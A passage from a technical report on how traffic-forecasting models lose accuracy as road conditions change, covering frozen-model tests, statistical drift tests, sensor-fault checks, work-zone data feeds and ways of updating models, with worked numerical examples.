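| 883 California detectors, 2017 to 2018 | STID | 39.0 | 23.7 after fine-tuning | 65% |
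| Bay Area, average of 2002 to 2025 | Small graph network | 42.1 | 22.1 with yearly retraining | 91% |
| Central Coast, average of 2005 to 2025 | Small graph network | 27.4 | 11.9 with yearly retraining | 130% |

Comparing STID with the MLP helps explain why accuracy fell. STID is the MLP plus an embedding, a list of numbers that the model learns for each detector. On the Riverside and San Bernardino data, STID's error rose from 14.3 to 36.8 while the MLP's hardly changed, so the test year itself was no harder to forecast. The embeddings improved accuracy in the training year by describing each detector's traffic patterns at that time, but they increased the error when those patterns no longer applied.

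*EvoST* (Yin, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found smaller losses over a longer period. It tested five-year-old STAEformer models in six California districts, in January 2020 and January 2025. The old models' errors were 47.9% higher than those of models trained in the year of the test. Correcting each detector's forecasts based on recent errors, for both old and new models, reduced the gap to 17.7%. Much of the loss was therefore a consistent error that a simple correction could remove.

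With the same correction and two more districts included, the accuracy loss for five-year-old models was 18.0% for STAEformer, 9.1% for Graph WaveNet and 4.5% for STID. In a separate comparison, STAEformer's loss was 18.3% after five years, 21.7% after ten and 21.2% after fifteen, so it did not keep growing with age. Part of the loss came from the benchmark's choice to leave the time of day and the day of the week out of STAEformer's inputs. Adding them cut the five-year loss from 20.5% to 14.0%.

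These results are hard to reconcile with STAEformer losing 132% in one year. The districts and months differ, which may explain some of the gap. An error in matching detectors between years would also produce the pattern in the 2016 test. If the second year's file lists the detectors in a different order, a model with detector embeddings applies them to the wrong roads, while an MLP or LSTM that treats all detectors alike is unaffected. Anyone repeating the test should match detectors by their permanent identifiers, as Yin and colleagues did.

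The published one-year figures are also inconsistent. For a frozen Graph WaveNet on the PEMS04 flows, the embedding study gives an error of 48.1 in one table and 28.6 in another, which are 104% and 21% higher than the 23.6 after fine-tuning. There is good evidence that embeddings go out of date, since refitting only the embeddings recovered most of the five-year loss in *EvoST*, but much weaker evidence on how much accuracy a model loses in one year.

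The losses over two decades partly reflect poor initial training. In the Bay Area, only 16% of the possible test values for 2002 were valid, and the Central Coast model trained on six detectors. Still, both frozen models did worse than repeating the last reading, which gave errors of 27.7 and 15.3.

None of these studies reports a month-by-month curve of accuracy. They compare years, and each *EvoST* test covers only about six days in late January. An agency that wants to know whether its model stays accurate for three months or nine has to run the frozen-model test on its own data.

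### Large shifts that did no harm

Bishi and colleagues tested changes in conditions rather than age. In three datasets, they compared weekdays with weekends, peak hours with other hours, and one part of the network with another. In seven of the nine comparisons, the two ready-made models did as well or better under the changed conditions. (Grouping the San Diego detectors differently reduces this to six.)

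The size of a shift in traffic did not predict how much accuracy a model lost. One common measure of a shift sorts two sets of readings from lowest to highest, pairs them in that order and averages the gaps. In San Diego, this distance was 142 vehicles per 15 minutes between peak and off-peak traffic, yet errors fell by about a third. It was only 55 between weekdays and weekends, and errors rose. An alarm based only on this distance would have flagged the harmless change between peak and off-peak traffic first.

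The reason lies in how these models scale their inputs. Each subtracts the average of its recent readings, divides by their spread, makes a forecast and then reverses both steps. If f(x) is the forecast from readings x, then for any positive a and any b:

f(ax + b) = a × f(x) + b

Suppose readings of 100, 120 and 140 vehicles lead to a forecast of 160. If a holiday halves the readings to 50, 60 and 70, the forecast becomes 80. If the next reading also halves, the percentage error stays the same, even though the distance between the two sets of readings is large. A peak at a different hour can still increase the error, because scaling doesn't change the peak's timing.

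On San Diego weekends, a historical average had an error of 21.6 vehicles per 15 minutes, compared with 23.8 for TimesFM and 26.1 for Chronos-2. Chronos-2's error was 67% higher on Saturdays than on weekdays, but only 2% higher on Sundays. Networks trained on a year of local data that included weekends had lower errors, from 16.2 to 17.7.

The trained networks' accuracy on weekends depended on whether their training data included weekends. Graph WaveNet's weekend error was 29.3 after training only on weekdays, and 15.4 after training on the same amount of data from the whole week. Similarly, a model trained on data from September to June has no examples of summer holiday traffic, and more weekday data from those months won't provide any.

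### Road works, seasons and the 2020 lockdowns

There is little evidence on road works. Lyu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *DSETA*, describe travel-time forecasting at the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi, where irregular congestion accounted for about 60% of major prediction failures in 2024. That category includes crashes and holiday traffic, and the paper gives no separate figure for road works. It treats lasting changes to roads separately because they can permanently change when traffic peaks.

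An agency can estimate the effect itself by comparing roads near the works with similar roads elsewhere. If a frozen model's error rises from 12 to 18 vehicles near the works and from 12 to 13 on the other roads, the works account for about 5 of the 6 extra vehicles. The comparison roads must lie outside the diversion route. Detectors in the closed lane need a separate check, because a working detector in a closed lane and a dead detector both report zeros.

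The multi-year studies provide little evidence about seasonal effects because they hold the season constant by design. Yin, Lin and colleagues used only January data, and both one-year studies compared the same months. The weekend results are the nearest substitute, and they suggest that accuracy could fall substantially in a season missing from the training data. The frozen-model test has to run for more than a year to separate seasonal from lasting change. If a model trained on one January is 10% less accurate in July and 3% less accurate the next January, about 3 percentage points of the July loss are probably lasting and the other 7 seasonal.

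To measure the effect of lockdowns, the same 2024 benchmark uses speeds on 139 New York road segments. The models were trained on data from 1 March to 12 May 2019, then tested on the rest of that May and on the same dates in 2020. From the 2019 test to the 2020 test, Graph WaveNet's error rose by 42% and STID's by 33%, while the MLP's fell by 15% and the LSTM's by 13%. Emptier roads have steadier speeds, which may have made forecasting easier for any model that didn't rely on the previous year's traffic patterns.

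This test covered 19 days in one city, and it can't separate the lockdown's effect from the change in an ordinary year. The California flow models lost more accuracy between 2016 and 2017, when there was no lockdown. The January 2025 tests in *EvoST* used models from before the pandemic, but the headline average combines their results with those from January 2020.

### When the detectors change

A graph network's map of the road changes whenever the agency adds or removes a detector. For example, a model might forecast traffic at detector B from readings at B, at A upstream and at C downstream, giving A and C equal weight. If the agency removes A and the software gives A's weight to C, the model no longer receives any information about the traffic approaching B.

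New detectors can also change the links between old ones. Yin, Xue and colleagues calculate link strength from distance with the same formula as Li and colleagues, setting σ to the standard deviation of the distances between all pairs of detectors in a district. They drop links weaker than 0.1, so only detectors within 1.52σ of each other are linked. If σ is 20 km, two detectors 20 km apart have a link strength of 0.37, and the longest possible link is 30 km. If detectors on a distant new corridor raise σ to 25 km, the strength rises to 0.53 and the longest possible link to 38 km, even though the road between the two detectors hasn't changed.

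Some detector networks change far more than others. The Central Coast's yearly lists grew from 6 detectors in 2005 to 572 in 2025, and no detector appears in all of them. In the Central Coast, 240 of the 572 detectors (42%) appear in every list since 2018, compared with 91% of the Bay Area's 4,110. Each list reflects a single day, usually 1 January, so a missing detector may only have been offline that day.

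A detector installed after training has no embedding, so the software has to supply a substitute. *EvoST* started new detectors with the average embedding of the known detectors. In Orange County in 2020, the median corrected error of five-year-old models was 18% higher than that of up-to-date models at 251 new detectors, and 13% higher at the 1,920 detectors the models already included. Most of the accuracy loss at new detectors may therefore have come from the model's age. Yin, Xue and colleagues also found that, in two districts, training on all current detectors instead of a fixed set changed accuracy at the permanent detectors by less than 1%.

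Testing an old model with today's detector map can make it look more accurate than it would have been in live use. Yin, Xue and colleagues repeated one Bay Area test with only the detector coordinates available at the start of each year. The error rose by 2.7% overall and by 11.4% at new detectors, though part of the increase may be because the repeated test handled missing locations differently.

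The frozen-model test should score surviving and new detectors separately. In the Bay Area, the model retrained each year had an average error of 22.1 vehicles across all detectors but 18.7 at new ones. Adding such detectors lowers the overall average even if no forecast improves, which can hide a loss of accuracy at the surviving detectors.

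## Detecting that traffic has changed

The frozen-model test measures how much accuracy a model has lost, but only after months. To notice a change within hours or days, an agency needs software that tests each new batch of data and raises an alarm. Researchers call such programs drift detectors, but this report calls them drift tests to avoid confusion with the detectors in the road.

### Monitoring errors or inputs

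A drift test can monitor a model's forecast errors or its input data. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024) describe error monitoring as a test made after the prediction and input monitoring as one made before it. In their method, *REFOL*, each sensor updates its own copy of a forecasting model.

Error monitoring suits traffic forecasting because the actual traffic is measured soon after each forecast. Software can score a five-minute forecast after five minutes and an hour-ahead forecast after an hour, but it can't score a forecast if the detector that should supply the measurement has failed.

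Input tests need no forecast, so they also work on detectors that no model uses yet. But they respond to harmless changes too. Bishi and colleagues found that the largest shift in traffic in San Diego coincided with lower forecast errors.

Distance between inputs may matter more for signal control. Taschin and Tonguz (2025), in *Quantifying Distribution Shift in Traffic Signal Control with Histogram-Based GEH Distance*, compared traffic scenarios using GEH, a standard measure in traffic engineering:

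GEH = √(2 × (new flow − old flow)² ÷ (new flow + old flow))

A rise from 1,000 to 1,200 vehicles an hour scores 6.0, and a rise from 100 to 120 scores only 1.9. In 20 simulated scenarios, larger distances correlated with longer travel times, most strongly for a learned controller.

A rise in errors doesn't prove that a model needs refitting either. *What Changed?* (2026) ran error-based tests on artificial data in which the inputs changed but their relation to the answer did not. The tests raised alarms even after calibration had removed all false alarms on unchanged data, so the alarms alone were not a good reason to retrain.

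### Cumulative sums

A small rise in prediction error that lasts a week is rarely due to chance, though a single bad day can be. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test detects sustained rises by adding up how far the error departs from its usual level over time.

1. Calculate the normal error from a period when the model worked well.
2. Each day, subtract the normal error and a fixed allowance from that day's error.
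3. Add the result to a running sum, and reset the sum to zero if it becomes negative.
4. Raise an alarm when the sum reaches the alarm level.

new sum = max(0, old sum + today's error − normal error − allowance)

Suppose the normal error is 20 vehicles, the allowance is 2 and the alarm level is 20. Road works raise the error to 27. The sum then grows by 27 − 20 − 2 = 5 a day, and the alarm sounds on the fourth day. In general:

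days to alarm = alarm level ÷ (rise in error − allowance)

A rise of 3 vehicles takes 20 days to detect. A rise of 2 or less may go unnoticed for much longer, because the allowance cancels it. A common choice for the allowance is half the smallest rise worth detecting.

A football match that raises one day's error to 42 would set off this alarm by itself. Capping the amount added each day at 10 prevents that without delaying the response to the road works.

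*Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) applies CUSUM to the prediction errors of self-driving cars because CUSUM minimises the worst-case detection delay for a given limit on false alarms. The number of false alarms depends heavily on how much the errors vary. If daily errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 4 vehicles, a standard approximation gives one false alarm per sensor about every 940 days, compared with every 72 days if the standard deviation is 6.

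The Page–Hinkley test replaces the fixed normal error with the average of all errors so far. Wang et al. (2025), in *Robust Outlier Detection and Low-Latency Concept Drift Adaptation for Data Stream Regression*, give the quantity it tracks:

sum of (error − average error so far − allowance)

In the usual version, the alarm sounds when this sum has risen a set amount above its lowest point. After 60 days with an error of 20, the same road works raise the sum by 18.9 in four days, which is still below that amount, so the alarm sounds on the fifth day. The sum rises more slowly because the high errors have already raised the average slightly. When accuracy falls slowly, the average rises almost as fast as the errors, so this test can miss the change.

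### Adaptive windows

ADWIN (adaptive windowing) searches recent errors for the point where their average changed. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) and Wang et al. describe the procedure.

1. Add the newest error to a window of past errors.
2. Split the window into an older and a newer part, trying different split points.
3. Signal a change if the two averages differ by more than a threshold.
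4. After a signal, discard the older part.

threshold = √(ln(4n ÷ δ) ÷ 2m)

Here n is the number of errors in the window, m is the harmonic mean of the lengths of the two parts, and δ sets how often false alarms may occur. The formula assumes that every error lies between 0 and 1.

An agency could meet that condition by dividing its errors by 100, in which case the road works raise the error from 0.20 to 0.27. With 30 days before the change, 30 days after it and δ at 0.05, the threshold is 0.38. The difference is only 0.07, so a month of road works causes no alarm. By this formula, the test would need more than 1,200 days on each side to detect the change. Some software uses a tighter threshold based on the errors' variance, so an agency should check which version it has.

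*AdaptLSTM* (2026), a study of forecasting cloud-computing workloads, had a similar result. In four scenarios of about 300 steps each, neither ADWIN nor DDM, which tracks a model's mistake rate, signalled a change. Page–Hinkley signalled once in each scenario. Updating the model every eighth step without a drift test gave more accurate forecasts than relying on any of the three tests.

Tuning the settings doesn't always help. *What Changed?* tuned each test to avoid false alarms on unchanged data. With those settings, ADWIN missed 60% of the changes in one artificial benchmark and Page–Hinkley missed all of them. DDM gave false alarms at every setting.

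### Comparing two samples

Two-sample tests check whether recent readings could have come from the same traffic as older ones. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one quantity at a time.

1. Take a reference sample, such as weekday speeds between 8:00 and 9:00 in the training data.
2. Take an equal number of recent readings from the same hour.
3. For every speed, calculate the share of each sample at or below it.
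4. Find the largest gap between the two shares, and raise an alarm if it exceeds the threshold.

For a 1% false-alarm rate and n readings in each sample, the threshold is about 1.63 × √(2 ÷ n). Suppose 30% of the reference speeds are at or below 80 km/h, compared with 50% of the recent ones, and no other speed shows a larger gap. This gap of 0.20 triggers an alarm with 200 readings in each sample, where the threshold is 0.163, but not with 50, where the threshold is 0.326.

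A version called KSWIN compares the newest readings in a sliding window with a random sample of the older ones. Wang et al. give its threshold as √(ln α ÷ r), where α is the false-alarm rate and r is the sample size. Because α is below 1, ln α is negative, so anyone coding this formula has to put a minus sign before ln α, inside the square root.

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares several quantities together. A lane closure may leave the overall mix of speeds and the overall mix of flows almost unchanged, while slow speeds start to occur at flows that used to move freely. To detect this, the software gives each pair of readings a similarity between 0 and 1 and calculates:

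MMD² = average similarity within the old sample + average similarity within the new sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples

If traffic is unchanged, all three averages are nearly equal and the result is close to zero. If the averages are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, the result is 0.4. The software then shuffles the readings between the samples, perhaps 100 times. If hardly any of the shuffles give a result that large, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

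*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) compared such tests on census data over 30 simulated days. With 200 records a day and no real change, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised false alarms on an average of 0.2 days. When one variable shifted, it raised an alarm on up to 90% of the affected days. MMD raised no false alarms at that sample size but detected almost nothing with its default settings. The population stability index, a histogram measure popular in industry, raised false alarms on an average of 1.6 days with 200 records a day and on all 30 days with 50 records a day.

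### Cycles, holidays and correlated errors

The usual versions of these tests assume a stable normal level and independent readings. Traffic has neither.

Suppose a model's error averages 20 vehicles over the day but 30 in each of three rush hours. A CUSUM that checks hourly errors against the daily average adds 8 in each rush hour. It reaches 24 by the third, so the alarm sounds every morning. The remedy is a separate baseline for each weekday and hour:

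standardised error = (error − usual error for that weekday and hour) ÷ usual spread for that weekday and hour

Oleyaeimotlagh, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Quickest Change Detection in Statistically Periodic Processes with Unknown Post-Change Distribution*, built a CUSUM with 288 baselines, one for each five-minute slot of the day. It monitors vehicle counts directly. Each count adds to the sum according to how much better it fits a "changed" pattern than the normal one:

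addition = count × ln(changed mean ÷ normal mean) − (changed mean − normal mean)

With a normal mean of 150 and a changed mean of 120, a count of 118 adds 3.7 to the sum and a count of 150 subtracts 3.5. Oleyaeimotlagh and colleagues applied the test to Interstate 10 in Los Angeles, with weekdays as the normal pattern and weekends or holidays as the changed one. The sum rose sharply at weekends and around Labor Day, so the test responds to a known kind of change. However, a baseline of weekdays alone would cause a false alarm every Saturday. They report no figures for detection delay or false alarms in the traffic experiment.

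Other researchers remove the cycles before testing for change. *Switching Scheme* (2020) does this for New York taxi demand, and *Real-time Drift Detection on Time-series Data* (2021) proposes a general method.

Removing the weekly cycle from traffic data still leaves the yearly one. *Change-Point Detection With Multivariate Repeated Measures* (2025) compared whole weeks of New York taxi data over 60 weeks and found four main changes, which fell around Lunar New Year, spring break, Halloween and Christmas. All are real changes in travel, but a model that has already learned these yearly patterns does not need to be replaced when they occur.

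With several years of data, an agency can compare each period with the same season in other years. *CESNET-TimeSeries26* (2026) did this for traffic on a computer network. Christmas and the summer break differed from the baseline by only 0.5 to 1.2 standard deviations, while a partial outage differed by 3.0 and a change to the network's structure by 5.6.

Year-over-year comparison can reduce false alarms, but it can also miss real changes. *Seasonal false alarms in customer churn and decline early-warning systems* (2026) tested it on simulated customer data and found that it cut the false-alarm rate from 28.7% to 0.23% when the seasonal peak gradually moved by four months. In another simulation, year-over-year comparison detected 70% of real declines, while comparing neighbouring periods detected 86%.

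Correlated errors cause false alarms even when the baseline is perfect. After a crash, for example, many five-minute errors in a row are high. If the correlation between successive errors is 0.8 and fades steadily, a day's 288 errors contain as much information as 288 × (1 − 0.8) ÷ (1 + 0.8) = 32 independent ones. A test that treats all 288 as independent underestimates the uncertainty by a factor of three, which raises its false-alarm rate from the intended 1% to about 22%.

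Using one average per day removes most of this correlation but delays an alarm by up to a day. An agency that needs faster alarms can keep the five-minute errors, run the test on data from a past year with no lasting changes in traffic, and choose the alarm level that gives a tolerable number of false alarms.

Missing data complicate all of these tests. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) describes a forecasting system for computer capacity that joins the next available reading to the last one so that testing can continue. With traffic, this could place a 10:00 reading directly after one from 7:00, so each reading has to keep its original time and baseline. The system also checks for alarms only once a week, which can delay detection by several more days.

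### Thousands of sensors

Testing 5,000 sensors daily at a 1% false-alarm rate gives 50 false alarms a day. Even the CUSUM above, with one false alarm per sensor every 940 days, would give about five a day. The table shows the drawbacks of the main remedies when road works raise a sensor's daily error by 7 vehicles, assuming independent errors with a standard deviation of 4.

| Remedy | False alarms across 5,000 sensors | Cost |
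|---|---|---|
| None (1% test on each sensor) | 50 a day | – |
| Alarm only after two failed tests in a row | One every two days | At least one more day |
| Test the average of each group of 20 neighbours | 2.5 a day | Hides a change at a single sensor |
| Divide the 1% by 5,000 (Bonferroni correction) | One every 100 days | Typically needs 7 days of data instead of 2 |
| Raise the CUSUM alarm level from 20 to 40 | One a month instead of five a day | Alarm on day 8 instead of day 4 |

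The detailed tables in Singh's paper show identical false-alarm counts with and without the Bonferroni correction, although Singh reports that the correction substantially reduced false alarms. Without correction, fourteen independent tests at the 5% significance level would raise at least one false alarm on about half of all days. The supposedly uncorrected Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised one on less than one day in 30, so the software had probably corrected both versions.

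Another approach limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure starts from each sensor's p-value, the chance of seeing at least as large a change if nothing had happened. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies:

p-value ≤ permitted share × rank ÷ number of sensors

That sensor and all those ranked above it get an alarm. Suppose a bypass clearly changes traffic at 200 of 5,000 sensors, and the agency permits a 10% share of false alarms. The procedure gives about 220 alarms, of which about 20 are false, which is acceptable on the day a bypass opens. On a day when nothing has changed, any alarm is false, but the procedure raises at least one alarm on at most about 10% of such days.

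Continuous monitoring makes this harder. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a survey, warns that under one such method the threshold rises over time, so a late change can take a long time to detect. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) gives a way to limit the number of false alarms instead. If an agency sets the limit at 0.1 a day, the third false alarm arrives after at least 30 days on average. *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (2025) extends false-discovery control to networks that gain and lose sensors.

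*CoMemNet* (Wu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) updates a forecasting model on a fixed share of existing sensors, plus any new ones, without using an alarm. It runs a fast-changing and a slow-changing copy of the model and selects the existing sensors for which the two copies' internal features differ most. This keeps the workload predictable, but the method selects the same share of old sensors even when nothing has changed.

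### Results on real traffic

Few studies measure how quickly drift tests detect changes in real traffic, because archives rarely record when a lasting change began. As *Switching Scheme* explains, researchers therefore usually judge a drift test by the accuracy of the forecasting model that relies on it.

Liu and colleagues tested for traffic changes in two datasets, PEMS-BAY and METR-LA. Their test compares a sensor's latest inputs with those from its last update, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. If the divergence passes a threshold, the sensor's model updates. For hour-ahead forecasts on PEMS-BAY, the mean absolute error was 2.08 mph (3.3 km/h), compared with 2.42 mph (3.9 km/h) for a similar network trained once. The improvement comes from testing and updating together, so it doesn't show how many of the detected changes were real.

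*Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Park, Chiang and Milani, 2025) tests whether software can separate one-off anomalies from lasting changes. Its method, AnDri, keeps a library of normal traffic patterns. A pattern is active while enough recent traffic resembles it, and AnDri scores new traffic by its distance from the nearest active pattern. If none is active, AnDri groups the recent data to look for a new normal pattern. An old pattern, such as holiday traffic, can become active again without being relearned.

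On hourly data from California highways, AnDri scored a random anomaly higher than a random normal stretch 82% of the time, while six other live methods did so 31% to 75% of the time. But AnDri's best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.38, so an operator would still get many false alarms, miss many anomalies, or both. Park and colleagues also labeled the anomalies using deviations in the traffic data, which are weaker evidence than a log of crashes.

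A worked example shows that waiting for one more stretch of data before reporting can prevent false alarms at the start of a new pattern. A diversion looks like an anomaly on its first day, but a second day of it suggests a new routine.

An agency can measure detection delay and false alarms itself using past road works with known start dates. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) gives clear scoring rules. Suppose works began on 3 March and the agency allows ten days for detection. An alarm on 6 March is a true detection with a delay of three days, a second alarm on 9 March is a repeated alarm, and one on 25 March is a false alarm. Without a separate category for repeats, a test that raises an alarm every day after a change would appear very good or very bad, depending on whether the repeats counted as true detections or false alarms.

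### Sensor fault or traffic change

*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) points out that data can change because of the process, its environment or the sensor. A drift test alone can't distinguish these causes, so someone has to investigate each alarm before updating the model. These investigations use data that many agencies already have.

| Check | Suggests a sensor fault | Suggests a traffic change |
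|---|---|---|
| Which sensors raised alarms | One, or all those on one cabinet or phone line | Several neighbours on separate equipment |
| Neighbouring counts | No longer add up | Still add up |
| Probe data | Unchanged | Changed at the same time |
| Repair log | Work on the detector that day | No work recorded |
| Work-zone feed | No closure nearby | A closure or diversion |

If a loop's rush-hour count falls from 15 to 9 vehicles per 30 seconds while the stations before and after it still count 15, with no ramps between them, the loop is probably faulty. If the loop and both stations count 9, and detectors on a new bypass count the other 6, traffic has moved to the bypass.

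Software can automate this comparison. *Optimal Detection of Faulty Traffic Sensors Used in Route Planning* (2017) predicts the reading of each of 40 sensors in downtown Los Angeles from its nearest neighbours and treats a large difference between the predicted and actual readings as a sign of a fault. The simulated faults were overcounts of 3 to 7% and undercounts of 7 to 13%, which are small enough to be easy to confuse with ordinary variation.

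Probe data can show whether a detector that reports zeros all day is dead or its road is closed, which the rule-based fault checks can't determine. If 1,000 vehicles an hour normally pass and 5% are probes, about 50 probes should appear each hour. If they still do, the detector is dead. If none appear, the road is almost certainly closed, provided that the probe feed works. On a road with 20 vehicles an hour, only one probe is expected each hour, so the agency would need to wait several hours to tell. Probe data can't distinguish a dead detector from a single closed lane, because it rarely shows which lane a vehicle is in.

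The repair log identifies jumps in flow that come from a repaired detector and call for correcting the old data.

How long a change lasts is a less reliable clue. *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (2024) uses duration to separate faults in ship motors, which develop within hours, from drift, which lasts more than a day. On roads, duration separates a crash from a lasting change in traffic, but it can't reliably separate a broken loop from one, because a loop can stay broken for years.

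### Work-zone feeds

Road works are the easiest change to explain because they are planned. In the United States, agencies publish data about them in a common format, the Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx). The National Academies' *Uses of Smart Work Zone Devices for Work Zone Data Feeds* (2025) describes its two feeds. Road agencies use the Work Zone Feed to publish the location and status of works and detours, and equipment suppliers use the Device Feed to send agencies live data from the site.

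The national registry held 40 active feeds in June 2026, according to the U.S. DOT Volpe Center's *Enhanced Work Zone Data Exchange Program Improves Roadway Safety* (2026). A formal successor, the Connected Work Zones standard, appeared in 2025. Colorado adopted it first, followed by Massachusetts and Illinois. Software that reads the feeds may therefore have to handle both formats for some time.

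Road work often differs from the plans. The National Academies give the example of a 10-mile (16 km) work zone scheduled for three weeks, from 11 p.m. to 6 a.m. On a given night, crews may occupy only 3 of those miles (5 km) and stay until 6:30. Emergency repairs don't appear in the plans. Asking workers to report when they start and finish has often failed because they are focused on the work.

Smart arrow boards report their position and the arrow displayed whenever they have power. The extra equipment costs a few hundred dollars per board, and a technician can add it to an existing board in 60 to 75 minutes. Some boards also report their speed, which shows when a crew has left a board on while driving it to another site.

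An agency can use the feed to label alarms automatically. If a sensor raises an alarm within, say, 5 km of an active closure, the software marks the change as expected and temporary, and nobody retrains the model on it. The software should still record the alarm, because resurfacing crews sometimes cut the sensor loops in the road. The time window also needs a margin, or the work that ran until 6:30 would cause an unexplained alarm just as the morning rush begins.

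Forecasting models can also take the closures as an input, so that their forecasts account for the change from the start. *Accounting for Work Zone Disruptions in Traffic Flow Forecasting* (2024) does this for roads in Virginia, and *An Attention-Based Multi-Context Convolutional Encoder-Decoder Neural Network* (2024) combines work-zone records with loop data in Maryland. Such a model needs past closures in its training data, so an agency that wants one should start archiving its work-zone feed now.

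## Updating the model without making it worse

Once an agency has confirmed that traffic itself has changed, its options range from adjusting the forecasts to replacing the model. The table lists them in order of effort.

| Option | What changes | Data needed | How fast it works | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the output | An amount added to each forecast | A few days of forecast errors | Within days | Misses a peak that has moved |
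| Adapt at test time | A few correction factors per detector | Each new measurement | From about an hour after a change | Follows a faulty detector |
| Fine-tune | Some or all of the model's weights | Days to weeks of readings | Minutes to hours | Loses accuracy in other seasons |
| Learn continually | The weights, again and again | New readings and some record of old ones | Hourly to yearly | Passes one bad update on to the next |
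| Retrain fully | All the weights, from a random start | Months to a year or more | Minutes to a day | Learns from outdated traffic, or lacks a season |
| Replace the model | The design, and often the inputs | As for retraining, or local readings alone if pretrained | Weeks, with testing | Brings weaknesses that nobody has found yet |

### Correcting the output

The simplest update leaves the model alone and adds each detector's average recent error to its forecasts:

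corrected forecast = forecast + average of recent (measured − forecast)

If a model forecast 150 vehicles for the morning peak on each of the past five weekdays, and the detector counted 120 on average, the correction is −30 vehicles. In the *EvoST* tests, a correction based on recent errors restored much of the accuracy that five-year-old models had lost.

A single correction for the whole morning fails if the peak moves. Suppose the model forecasts 100 vehicles at 7:30 and 150 at 8:00, but the peak now comes half an hour earlier and the detector counts 150 and then 100. The errors are +50 and −50, which average to zero, so the correction is zero. A separate correction for each half-hour would fix both forecasts, but each would be estimated from much less data. If the error at 7:30 varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 20 vehicles, the average of five days has a standard error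 of about 9 vehicles.

### Adapting while the model runs

Test-time adaptation makes small corrections continuously while the model is in use. Chen and Liang's method freezes the forecasting network and learns to correct its output.

1. Split each detector's forecast for the next hour into a constant level and waves of different lengths (a Fourier transform).
2. Multiply the size of each group of waves by one factor, and shift the group in time by another.
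3. Add the waves together again to get the corrected forecast.
4. Once the detector has measured the whole hour covered by an old forecast, move the factors one small step in the direction that would have reduced that forecast's error.

With four groups, each detector has eight factors, so the 307 detectors in PEMS04 need 2,456 factors in total. A larger factor on the constant level raises the whole forecast. Shifting a one-hour wave by 30 degrees moves it by five minutes.

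On four standard California flow datasets, the method usually reduced errors by less than 2%. The test periods in these datasets follow soon after training, so there was little for it to correct. The gains were larger when the model was poorly prepared for the test data. When Chen and Liang cut the training data to a tenth, about half the gains exceeded 2%. The largest gain came from an energy dataset with a drastic shift, where the error fell by a third.

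On the largest California dataset, the method added at most 3.8 minutes to the whole test, while training the underlying network took up to 14 hours. Using more samples or more steps for each update changed the error by less than 1%.

Its main weakness is that it treats every measurement as correct. If a loop starts missing 40% of vehicles, the factors gradually lower the forecasts to match the faulty counts. An agency can limit this by capping the correction at, say, 20% of the forecast and raising an alarm when a detector's correction reaches the cap. The method also reacts late, because a full hour of measurements after a crash is not available until an hour later, when the queue may already be clearing.

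### Fine-tuning and prompts

Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a smaller, newer dataset. Unlike an output correction, it can correct the relations the model has learned between detectors. For example, if a new ramp sends traffic from detector A to detector C instead of B, fine-tuning can change how strongly readings at A affect the forecasts for B and C.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Prompt Learning for Traffic Forecasting*, present a lighter version called SimpleST. It freezes the forecasting network and trains a small "prompt" network that edits the readings before they enter it:

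edited readings = readings + output of the prompt network

The prompt has less than 2% as many weights as the whole model. Training adjusts those weights so that the prompt's edits make the frozen network's forecasts as accurate as possible. If traffic hasn't changed, the edits should stay near zero.

Zhang and colleagues tested SimpleST with four networks on five California datasets. SimpleST had a lower mean absolute error than ordinary fine-tuning in 19 of the 20 comparisons, but the median improvement was only 2.7%. Fine-tuning did better in the remaining comparison, which used a network called ASTGNN on the PEMS08 dataset (15.98 against 16.24).

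The headline claim that SimpleST is up to 46 times faster is based on a comparison with the slowest rival. In the same test, SimpleST took 3.1 minutes and fine-tuning took 8.4. Across all 20 comparisons, SimpleST was between 1.0 and 4.1 times as fast as fine-tuning. The speedup is limited because each training step still runs through the frozen network, forwards to make a forecast and backwards to work out how to change the prompt.

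The experiment also provides little evidence about very recent changes. Zhang and colleagues tuned on the last two weeks of the training period and left a validation period before the test, so on PEMS-BAY the tuning data ended 36 days before the test began.

### How models lose earlier knowledge

A model that trains only on new data can become worse at situations it used to handle well, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a model has learned that flow at 8:00 is 1.3 times the flow at 7:30, and the agency fine-tunes it during the school holidays, when the ratio is 1.1. On the first school day of September, the detector counts 1,000 vehicles an hour at 7:30. The model forecasts 1,100 for 8:00, but the actual flow is 1,300.

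Continual learning means updating a model repeatedly while trying to keep what it learned earlier. One technique, replay, mixes stored old samples into the new training data. In the example, equal numbers of term and holiday samples would give a ratio of about 1.2, which is wrong for both periods. Replay therefore works only if the model's inputs distinguish the two situations, for instance by marking school holidays.

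Another technique penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the old data:

training score = error on new data + strength × sum of [importance × (new weight − old weight)²]

A common measure of importance is how much the error on old data changes when the weight changes slightly. Suppose the error on the holiday data is (weight − 1.1)² and the old weight is 1.3. If strength times importance is 3, the best new weight is 1.25, so the model keeps most of what it had learned. If the product is 0.1, the weight falls to 1.12.

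Neither technique detects whether the old knowledge still applies. After a bypass opens, replaying samples from the old road and penalizing changes to the old weights both keep the model fitted to traffic patterns that won't return.

### Hourly and nightly updates at DiDi

DSETA, the travel-time system that Lyu and colleagues built for DiDi, handles temporary and lasting changes in separate updates. Each hour, it trains on the past hour's trips, updating only the part of the model that deals with individual road links. The part that deals with the driver, the weekday and the weather stays the same in this update.

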